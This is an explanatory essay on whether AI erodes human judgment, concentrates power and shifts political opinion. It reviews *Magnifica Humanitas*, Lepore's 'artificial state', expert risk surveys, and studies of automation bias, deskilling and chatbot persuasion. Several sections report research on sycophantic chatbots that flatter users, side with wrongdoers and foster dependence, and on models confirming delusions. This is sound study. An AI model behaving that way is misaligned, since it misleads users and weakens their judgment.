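# AI, human judgment, public opinion and concentrated power: the threat and the case for ethical oversight

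## The argument that AI threatens judgment, public opinion and the spread of power

Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) make a political argument. They say that unregulated AI weakens people's own judgment, gives a few actors unfair influence over public opinion, and concentrates economic and political power. They conclude that AI needs independent oversight with an ethical purpose, meaning oversight that exists to protect people and doesn't only check whether the product works. Calls for human oversight of AI predate ChatGPT. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, produced in 2019 by a group of experts advising the European Commission, put human agency and oversight first among seven requirements. In 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation that also asks for human oversight and accountability.

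Most of the debate concerns two kinds of software, language models and ranked feeds. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to produce useful answers, and the result underlies chatbots. A ranked feed is the stream of posts or videos that a social media company shows each user. For each item it could show, the company's software estimates how likely the user is to click, watch to the end or reply, multiplies each estimate by a weight the company chose, and puts the items with the highest totals on top. A company that doubles the weight on replies will tend to promote posts that people argue about, even if nobody there writes propaganda. With both kinds of software, a single choice by a few employees affects everyone who uses the product.

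The argument has five steps:

1. AI amplifies those who already hold money, expertise and data, because building and running the best systems takes all of these.
2. The same people can use AI to shape what others see and believe.
3. Reliance on AI weakens the judgment with which people would notice this and resist.
4. These effects together erode the ordinary checks on power, such as elections, competition and a free press.
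5. So society needs law and independent oversight.

Wealth that buys influence is an old problem, and the old answer was that audiences can think for themselves. The argument about AI differs because it claims that AI weakens the judgment this answer relies on. A critic could drop that claim and still have a case for regulation, but it would be a more ordinary one, close to the case for competition law or limits on campaign spending.

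The other four steps also don't fully support the conclusion. Someone could accept that AI concentrates power and still doubt that regulators would do better than competition between companies, or fear that an authority with control over AI would become another concentrated power.

### Autonomy, manipulation, power and domination

Much of the disagreement depends on the meaning of terms that philosophers have worked on for decades, such as autonomy. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires from desires about desires, using the example of an addict who wants the drug and also wants to stop wanting it. Gerald Dworkin used the same two levels in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), where he treated autonomy as a second-order capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and preferences, and to accept them or try to change them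 in the light of higher-order values. He also required procedural independence, meaning that nothing may subvert the reflection itself. This matters for AI because someone who has picked up their standards from a flattering chatbot might endorse every one of their opinions on reflection and still fail to meet this condition.

Autonomy is a person's capacity to form and act on their own judgments, for reasons they could examine and accept. A person can take advice and remain autonomous, as when a patient follows a doctor's recommendation but could ask why and refuse, or when someone asks a language model to compare two pension plans. Delegation reduces autonomy only when the person can no longer examine the result.

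Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in "Online Manipulation" (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions that works by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. A chatbot that tells a voter a candidate's tax plan would cost her £400 a year, and shows the calculation, is persuading her even if it changes her vote, because she can check the arithmetic and reject it. It would be manipulating her if it inferred from her messages that she worries late at night about burglary, and then brought up the candidate's opponent alongside crime stories at that hour, even if every story were true.

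Whether manipulation has to be hidden is disputed. Michael Klenk argued in 2022 that it is only sometimes hidden; a guilt trip, for instance, can work on a person who sees what is going on. For this subject, it seems better to define manipulation more widely, as influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, often without their knowledge. A label that reads "you are talking to an AI" would solve most of the problem if concealment were all that made manipulation wrong, but it may change very little under the wider definition.

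Discussions of power usually start with the sociologist Max Weber, who defined it as the chance of carrying out one's own will in a social relationship even against resistance. By that definition, power is concentrated when a few people or organisations can get the outcomes they want over the resistance of everyone else. Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that an actor can exercise power by winning an open fight, by keeping an issue off the agenda, or by shaping what people want so that no fight breaks out. Critics who say that AI companies influence belief are mostly making the third kind of claim, which is hard to test because people would be content whether their wants had been successfully shaped or left alone.

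Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines domination as being subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes, but who is still unfree because everything depends on the master's mood. On this view, a company dominates its users if it could tilt its chatbot's political answers and nobody outside could catch or stop it, even if it has never done so. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have objected that a power its holder is very unlikely to use takes away very little freedom. On their view, the case for oversight depends on evidence that abuse is likely, whereas for Pettit the lack of a check already harms users.

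Oversight is the proposed check. In 2007, the political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability as a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. On that model, oversight of AI means that someone other than the person using a power can see how it is used, demand reasons, correct it and stop it. A company that publishes a report about itself lets others see some of how it uses its power, but the report does not enable them to demand reasons, correct that use or stop it.

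### The case in *Magnifica Humanitas*

The fullest recent statement of the argument is Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later. The Holy See Press Office, in *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), pointed out that the signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers' right to organise against the industrial employers of 1891. The choice of date likens AI companies to those employers. Religion News Service, in *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026), described the 83-page letter as aimed directly at the power of Big Tech, with warnings about inequality and weakened democracy.

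Leo XIV makes his central political argument in paragraphs 95 to 110. He objects to the opacity of the private power behind AI, warns about systems that give people ready-made answers, and asks for accountability at every stage. He considers abstract ethics insufficient and rejects an AI morality decided by a few people.

The complaint about opaque private power combines the first step of the argument with something close to Pettit's idea of domination. Catholic Outlook's commentary *Magnifica Humanitas* criticizes private transnational actors for redefining "the conditions of access to public life", which is a larger charge than being rich. If citizens reach their news, their public services and one another through a company's systems, the company sets the terms on which anybody takes part and can change those terms without asking.

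The warning about ready-made answers is part of the claim about judgment. It concerns what happens to people who stop working things out for themselves, so it would apply even if every answer were correct. This makes it harder to dismiss by pointing to better models. It is also a claim about psychology, so papal authority is not evidence for or against it.

The argument calls for accountability at every stage because AI reaches people through several parties. A developer builds and trains the system, a deployer such as a bank or hospital uses it on customers or patients, and an employee reads the output. When something goes wrong, each can blame another, and a rule that binds only one of them doesn't prevent this.

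The objection to a morality decided by a few is the most interesting of these objections because it applies even to well-meaning companies. A developer that trains its model to follow a long and careful statement of values has answered the complaint that it has no ethics, but not the question of who gave it the job of choosing values for everyone else. The objection also applies to ethical oversight, since a church, or a panel of ethicists whom nobody elected and nobody can remove, would also be a few people deciding. Anyone who wants oversight "with an ethical purpose" therefore needs to explain who sets the purpose and how the public can revise it.

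Some of Leo XIV's claims rest on theology, and an unbeliever has no reason to accept them. He opens with humanity "created by God in all its grandeur" and facing a choice between a new Tower of Babel and a city built well. He grounds human dignity in the idea of the person as an image of the Triune God, and he answers transhumanism, the hope of surpassing human limits through technology, with a doctrine of grace.

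A second group comes from Catholic social teaching but has secular counterparts. Subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them, is also a principle of the European Union's treaties. The universal destination of goods, the idea that the world's goods exist for everyone's benefit, overlaps with several secular theories of fair distribution.

The argument for oversight rests on the claims about opacity, private power, passive users and missing accountability. These claims are either factual or a matter of ordinary political morality, so they need no theology. A secular reader who leaves out the theology does lose the reason for treating dignity as something no gain in efficiency can outweigh, but Kant and Pettit each offer a different replacement.

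### A secular version

Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, reaches much the same conclusion without religious premises. According to *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (Tech Times UK, 2026), she introduced the idea of the "artificial state" in *The New Yorker* in 2024, calling it the "factory farming of public life", and has since expanded it into a book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*. On the podcast *Hard Fork*, she described it as rule "not by the consent of people but by machines that are making decisions", with corporations controlling the machines. She thinks this state has not yet arrived, but that companies are building it by taking over public functions one at a time and filtering what citizens learn about news, elections and candidates.

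Lepore stands out for attacking fatalism about AI. People in the industry often present AI as something that will happen whatever anyone wants, which she calls a "bogus premise". She has a point, since the belief that regulation is futile protects those who would otherwise be regulated. She also traces the filtering of political information back through social media to television and radio. This history makes her account less of a panic about one new product, but if the artificial state was growing long before chatbots, rules for AI alone will not stop it.

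Her appeal to the popular will is weaker. She said on the podcast that people want neither AI nor data centres. Yet Tech Times UK also reports, as a sign of the artificial state's advance, that people increasingly ask chatbots for political advice. Both can be true, since people can use a tool every day and still vote against the data centre that runs it, or feel they have no real choice about using it. But a remark in an interview is not enough to establish what the public wants, which requires evidence from surveys and votes.

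### How experts rank the danger

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries how the dangers of AI compare with one another. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's scores and reasons, and then revise their answers. Of the 272 specialists, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

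For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the field divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as global democratic collapse.

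| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Loss of human agency | below 3.44 | above 5% | 5–10% |

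Centralised power scored within two hundredths of a point of weapons and cyberattacks. When all the experts, whatever their field, picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included centralised power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Loss of human agency, which covers people handing key decisions to AI and becoming "cognitively enfeebled", fell outside the top five for both severity and concern.

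The panel's ranking of the risks is more useful than its percentages. The 18% is for a category that combines concentrated power with the unfair distribution of benefits, so it is not the probability of tyranny. An expert thinking only of inequality would have raised the score. Only 80 of the 272 experts counted this risk among their fields, and the 95% interval runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, many of them volunteers, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. The percentages for different risks also can't be added together because the categories overlap, as MIT Sloan pointed out in *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

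Even the ranking probably understates the harm to judgment. Experts were given ten kinds of damage to consider, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms and privacy, but none was a decline in people's ability to think for themselves. A slow harm that kills no one scores low on such a scale. The results for overreliance on AI, a related risk, hint at this, since it ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the experts' top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the scale may have missed something the experts cared about, but allow that the experts may have named whatever was most vivid to them.

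Some written comments link the two dangers, much as the five steps do. One expert imagined people leaving more and more decisions to the tools of the top two AI companies, which would weaken their critical thinking and increase the owners' influence. The experts disagreed about who should address the loss of agency. One held the user primarily responsible, which suggests education as a remedy. Another named the developer, whose design choices come before anything a user does.

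Across nearly all the risks, the panel judged users and the public most vulnerable, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by companies will not be enough, because a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden alone while everyone benefits. This is decent support for the view that someone outside the companies has to act, though not for any particular kind of oversight, since the experts did not rate which measures work. The researchers also worry that competitive pressure gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker rules, in which case developers and governments would both fail in their responsibility.

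### What would make each premise false

Each step makes a claim about the world, so each could turn out wrong.

1. **AI amplifies those who are already strong.** This is false if the gains spread: if small firms and poorer countries benefit at least as much as the giants, if newcomers keep displacing incumbents, and if models that anyone can download stay close behind the best private ones. The evidence to look for is market shares, the price of computing power, and the length of that lag. Cheap access for users would not be enough by itself, because a person can have excellent access to a system that someone else controls.

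2. **They can use it to shape belief.** This fails if AI moves opinions no more than leaflets and television advertisements do, if the effect vanishes within days, or if rival persuaders cancel each other out. Experiments on persuasion can measure the size and the duration. Cancelling out is a separate matter, which depends on whether all sides have comparable tools and whether one company sits between all of them and the voter.

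3. **Reliance weakens judgment.** The direct test is to give some people AI for a while, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it. If the first group does as well or better, the claim is in trouble. The task matters, too. Losing the knack of formatting a bibliography is no threat to self-government, whereas losing the habit of asking whether a claim is true would be.

4. **The checks on power erode.** If courts, voters, competitors and journalists go on defeating AI companies and AI-equipped governments on matters those actors care about, the checks are holding. AI might even strengthen them, for example by helping a small newsroom read a million leaked documents. A stronger version of the premise, gradual disempowerment, is a forecast that rulers and firms will stop needing people's labour and consent, and good news about this year's elections can count only a little against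 it.

5. **Law and independent oversight are the answer.** All the rest could be true and this still be false, if competition and reputation corrected the harms at lower cost, or if overseers routinely fell under the influence of the companies they watch, or abused their own position. The record of existing laws is the place to look. One sort of evidence will not settle it, however. A long run of good behaviour by AI companies would reassure Carter and Kramer, and Pettit would reply that the master has been kind so far.

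## How relying on AI changes people's own judgment

The claim that reliance on AI weakens judgment covers four processes, and each needs its own evidence. People can accept a machine's wrong answer despite having grounds to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. They can lose an ability because they stop using it, which is deskilling. They can let the machine do thinking that they would otherwise have done, or learned to do, themselves. And they can become more certain of what they already believed because a chatbot flatters and agrees with them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A doctor who follows a bad suggestion may have lost no skill, and someone whose chatbot takes their side in a quarrel may reason as well as ever about other subjects.

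### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias starts when busy people reasonably stop checking every answer from a machine that is right, say, nine times out of ten. When the machine then makes a mistake, they overlook evidence that would have stopped them if they had been working alone. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained the bias in 2010 as a problem of limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), citing their analysis, adds that people skip checks most often under a heavy mental load. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of resulting error, in which people either act on wrong advice or fail to act because no alert appeared.

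In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

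The average doesn't show how physicians responded in the 48 decisions where they had been right and CORA was wrong. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when one seemed to. A citation is meant to help people check an answer, but if it looks relevant it can apparently persuade a trained reader to stop checking.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably, in which case the citation did not cause the change of mind. No physicians answered the questions a second time without AI, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from reconsidering the questions. Chanda and colleagues don't regard the pattern as blind deference, since physicians took CORA's correct advice and resisted its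 wrong advice at about the same rate, a little under two-thirds of the time.

Experiments in which researchers deliberately introduce AI errors give firmer evidence of cause. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly protect against this effect. Experience offers only partial protection. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a rating that supposedly came from AI. When the rating was right, the least and the most experienced both chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, deference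 also grows as an answer becomes harder to verify, which is a problem because those are the questions on which people most want help.

The harm can still be rare in practice. In the randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI. Adopting a wrong AI answer did harm in 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%), but the AI was wrong in only 120, so harm occurred in about a tenth of the observations where it was wrong. More accurate software will make fewer errors, but it may also give people less practice at catching those that remain.

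### Losing a skill

Deskilling should take longer to appear. A doctor looking for growths in the bowel normally scans the whole screen. If software draws a box around anything suspicious, this becomes less necessary, and a doctor who searches less carefully for long enough may search worse even when the software is off. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an experiment with colonoscopy videos in which viewers' eyes travelled less when they had the software.

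In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies unaided. The researchers compared 795 unaided procedures from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years' experience on average.

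A before-and-after comparison without a control group can't separate the effect of the software from anything else that changed that winter. Zhou worries mainly that the patients differed between the two periods in ways that statistical adjustment may not fully remove. Zhou also notes that the researchers did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which can strongly affect how much they find. But the known differences between the patients have opposite effects on detection, since the later patients were slightly younger, which lowers it, and more of them were men, which raises it. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. A change in attention or effort is a more likely explanation, and it would be easier to reverse.

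A newer study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the percentages below are not directly comparable between the two countries.

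| Study and doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, while using AI on other days | Unaided, after AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% | – |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a moderate loss, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect fades once the software is removed. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may have shown no loss because they never relied on the software, since they found no more with it than without it. The inexperienced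 doctors did benefit from it, but they were also gaining experience over roughly two years, which could hide a loss. The two studies share a researcher, Yuichi Mori.

The evidence for lasting deskilling in medicine is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it only in the Polish study. A three-year Japanese study found that doctors' unaided detection held up after they began using AI, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a reassuring signal. However, doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

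How much a loss of skill would matter depends on how often doctors have to work without the software. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which detection was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. A clinic that always used AI could therefore still detect more than it did before adopting it, even if unaided skill fell as far as it did in Poland. But Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that some doctors in the trials' comparison groups had become worse through using AI on other days, in which case the trials overstate the benefit.

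### Handing over the thinking

Unlike veteran doctors, who already have skills to lose, students who rely on AI may never acquire them. A student stuck on an equation normally learns by trying something, failing, finding the mistake and trying again. A chatbot instead gives them a finished solution that makes sense as they read it, so they can easily mistake following the solution for being able to produce it. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, partly blame the design of chatbots, because a single polished answer gives the user no reason to compare views, weigh trade-offs or look for gaps. They also cite research in which people's confidence in their own ability rose with chatbot use but their ability did not keep up.

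Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested whether students learn less with a chatbot in a study of nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, published in 2025 as "Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning". One group practised mathematics with only their books and notes. A second group also had a chatbot running GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A third had a tutoring version of the chatbot, with hints written by teachers and an instruction not to give away the answer. During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books and notes, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without one, and those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the group without a chatbot.

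Because Bastani and colleagues assigned classes at random, this is good evidence that the chatbot caused the difference. The students with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less. But each exam came soon after the practice and covered the same material, so the trial shows that these students learned less in those lessons, not that the chatbot did lasting damage to their ability to learn. The chatbot also got many of the problems wrong. Today's models rarely make mistakes in school mathematics, which could reduce the harm, or increase it by giving students even less reason to work through the steps.

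Some of the most widely quoted evidence is weaker than this. Zhou mentions a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, who recorded brain activity while people wrote essays and found the least engagement among those using ChatGPT. We would expect less engagement from anyone who hands over most of a task, so the finding is weak evidence about whether they could still do it alone.

School exercises also differ from the judgment that critics have in mind, which includes deciding what is true and what one ought to do. The largest body of evidence on that kind of judgment comes from real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million of them, all from Claude.ai during one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which runs Claude.ai. The paper defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leads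 someone to false beliefs, to value judgments that are not authentically theirs, or to actions that don't fit their values. This is close to what philosophers mean by a loss of autonomy, and it deliberately excludes any loss of skill that has none of these effects.

Researchers can't see a user's true values in a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". In the case of moral judgment, for example, "mild" meant occasionally asking for the AI's opinion, and "severe" meant systematically leaving moral questions to it. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's.

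Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, made up 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues note that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common when people asked about their lives, occurring in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% on health, compared with less than 1% on software development.

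In some conversations, users asked what to write to a partner, sent the AI's words unchanged, and came back for the next message. Others asked whether they were in the wrong, or whether a partner was manipulating them, and accepted the AI's answer. Some who had sent an AI-drafted message immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In 0.018% of conversations, the researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values, and in 0.048% they found signs that someone had adopted a false belief. Both figures are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets a decision a month later has no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

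Conversation logs show how people use AI, but not how it affects them later. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone who asked for twenty scripts had lost the ability to write a message or was having a bad week. They also studied only one company's users, and the grading was imperfect. Some conversations were flagged because the user supposedly treated the AI as a master, when in fact the user had made the AI call them "Master". In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, worrying patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or only the kind of user who leaves a rating had changed.

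### Being told one was right

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers. People tend to like agreement, so this training can push a model towards agreeing with them. For example, a user describes a quarrel from their own side, and the model replies that they acted reasonably. The user feels more certain they were right and less inclined to apologise. They also think the advice was good, so they return for more and may rate it highly, which feeds back into training.

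Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested much of this sequence. They first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed a user's actions 49% more often. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

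They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that didn't flatter. On seven-point scales, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. In an experiment with written scenarios, telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a person made no difference, so labelling advice as AI-generated may do little to reduce this kind of influence.

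The researchers measured what people intended to do straight after one conversation, so they can't say whether anyone failed to apologise the following week. They also had no group without a chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the other version making people less certain. The gap would then reflect a benefit of honest advice as much as a harm of flattery. They tested models, including GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, that are well behind current ones, so the 49% figure applies to an earlier generation.

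A longer study found smaller effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ). The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on intellectual humility or on the time people spent with others.

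The two lines of research differ on how the harm comes about. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict, and suggested that this narrows the user's view. But when Ibrahim and colleagues tested 1,099 people after a single conversation about a conflict, those with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider their perspective less than those with the neutral one. The results may differ because Ibrahim's neutral chatbot took no side, whereas the unflattering replies in Cheng's written scenarios agreed with the consensus that the user was in the wrong. If so, the main harm of a flattering chatbot is that the user misses out on criticism that a frank friend might have offered.

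People also choose flattery when they have alternatives. In another of Ibrahim's experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt understood. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that Claude conversations with potential for disempowerment got more approval than average, as did those in which users had actually taken on false beliefs. Approval was well below average only where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. A developer who relies on ratings will notice the harms that users notice, and may miss or even reward the rest. Sharma and colleagues did find some limit to this incentive. When they tested an automated scoring model of the kind Anthropic uses in training, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

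### Uses that protect or build skill

The Turkish tutor avoided the harm of the plain chatbot by withholding the answer, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had only books. Other studies have found gains. Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that 194 physics students at Harvard learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active class on the same material, and in less time. They tested the students straight after each lesson, so this study also did not measure what students remembered a year later. In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned colonoscopy with AI performed better afterwards than those trained conventionally, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

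Warnings can help if they are about errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples with the help of a biased AI. Warning them that the AI could be wrong reduced how much of its bias they took on. In Cheng's experiment, just naming the AI as the source made no difference, so telling people how a system fails seems more useful than telling them what it is. Ghosh and colleagues go further and propose interfaces that show several personas with different views side by side. The idea is sensible, but they admit that researchers have hardly tested it on real users.

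All of these designs are at a commercial disadvantage because they make the product less pleasant or more work to use. A student whose AI tutor won't give the answer can ask another chatbot.

### Why not just delegate?

People have always handed thinking over to tools and experts, and have usually been better off for it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will weaken people's memories. The king may have been right, but few people would give up writing to have a better memory. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about satellite navigation, which gets people where they want to go even if they can no longer steer by the stars.

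Refusing to delegate to AI can also lead to deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients, in which AI read heart traces and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings had died, against 4.3% in the other group. Some trials also give reason to doubt how much doctors add to AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in a 2024 trial, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In two later trials, AI did help doctors, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than AI alone. If that becomes the normal result, doctors who insist on using their own judgment will be putting their own wishes ahead of their patients' health.

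The usual reply is that delegation preserves autonomy only if a person can check the result, switch to another source, or stop using the tool. A driver with satellite navigation can do all three by reading the road signs, buying a different map and finding the way home from memory. AI can weaken each of these abilities. The dermatologists could check CORA's sources, but a plausible citation still led many of them to drop a correct answer. If the Polish result holds up, a doctor who stops using AI for a day gives that day's patients somewhat worse care. Some Claude users told the chatbot that they could not think for themselves.

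This reply asks too much of individuals. Hardly any patient can check a surgeon's work, and few can do without surgery, yet we don't say that patients have lost their autonomy. They can trust surgeons because licensing boards, courts, and colleagues who give second opinions check the work for them. Sharma and colleagues note that doctors can also disempower patients, and that medicine has responded with ethical training and a strong norm of patient autonomy. So it may be enough for someone competent to check an AI's advice on the user's behalf, but a person who asks a chatbot whether to leave their husband has no comparable safeguard.

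It also matters what people delegate. The trials that favour delegation all score the results against known facts, such as a diagnosis or a death. Nobody can score a judgment about a marriage or a fair tax system that way. An expert's answer to such questions may be no better than a person's own considered view, so delegating them may not bring the gain in accuracy that justifies trusting a machine to read a heart trace. Democracy also depends on how people think about these questions, and none of these studies tested whether months of using AI make people worse at it.

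## How far chatbots can persuade people on political questions

Chatbots can also change political opinions directly, by arguing for one side. Whether a few actors could use AI to shape what everyone else believes depends on how much these conversations change people's views and how many people have them. Researchers have measured the size of the effect many times but have paid much less attention to the number of people reached, which may matter more.

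### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers recruit people online and ask how far they agree with a statement, for example that the minimum wage should rise. A computer then randomly assigns some of them to talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The others talk to a chatbot about something unrelated or don't talk to one at all. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference between their average answers that is too big to be luck must come from the conversation.

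Researchers report that difference in several ways, which are easy to confuse. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, an effect of 10 points means that the average answer moved by a tenth of the scale, not that one person in ten switched sides. Other researchers measure the share of people who support a policy, in which case an effect of 10 percentage points means ten more supporters in every hundred people.

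To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation:

effect = (average of the persuaded group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

If answers typically lie about 25 points from the average, a shift of 10 points is 0.4 standard deviations. A shift of 0.4 is large for political attitudes, and one of 0.03 is very small.

These experiments isolate the effect of a conversation well, but they guarantee that the conversation takes place. Researchers pay people to discuss a topic they might never have raised themselves, and usually measure the result within minutes.

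### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The smallest models could run on a laptop, and the largest included GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, then among the most advanced. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, people moved 9.4 points on a 100-point scale towards the side the model argued for.

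A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original shift in their views remained. The models were also more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message they had written, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

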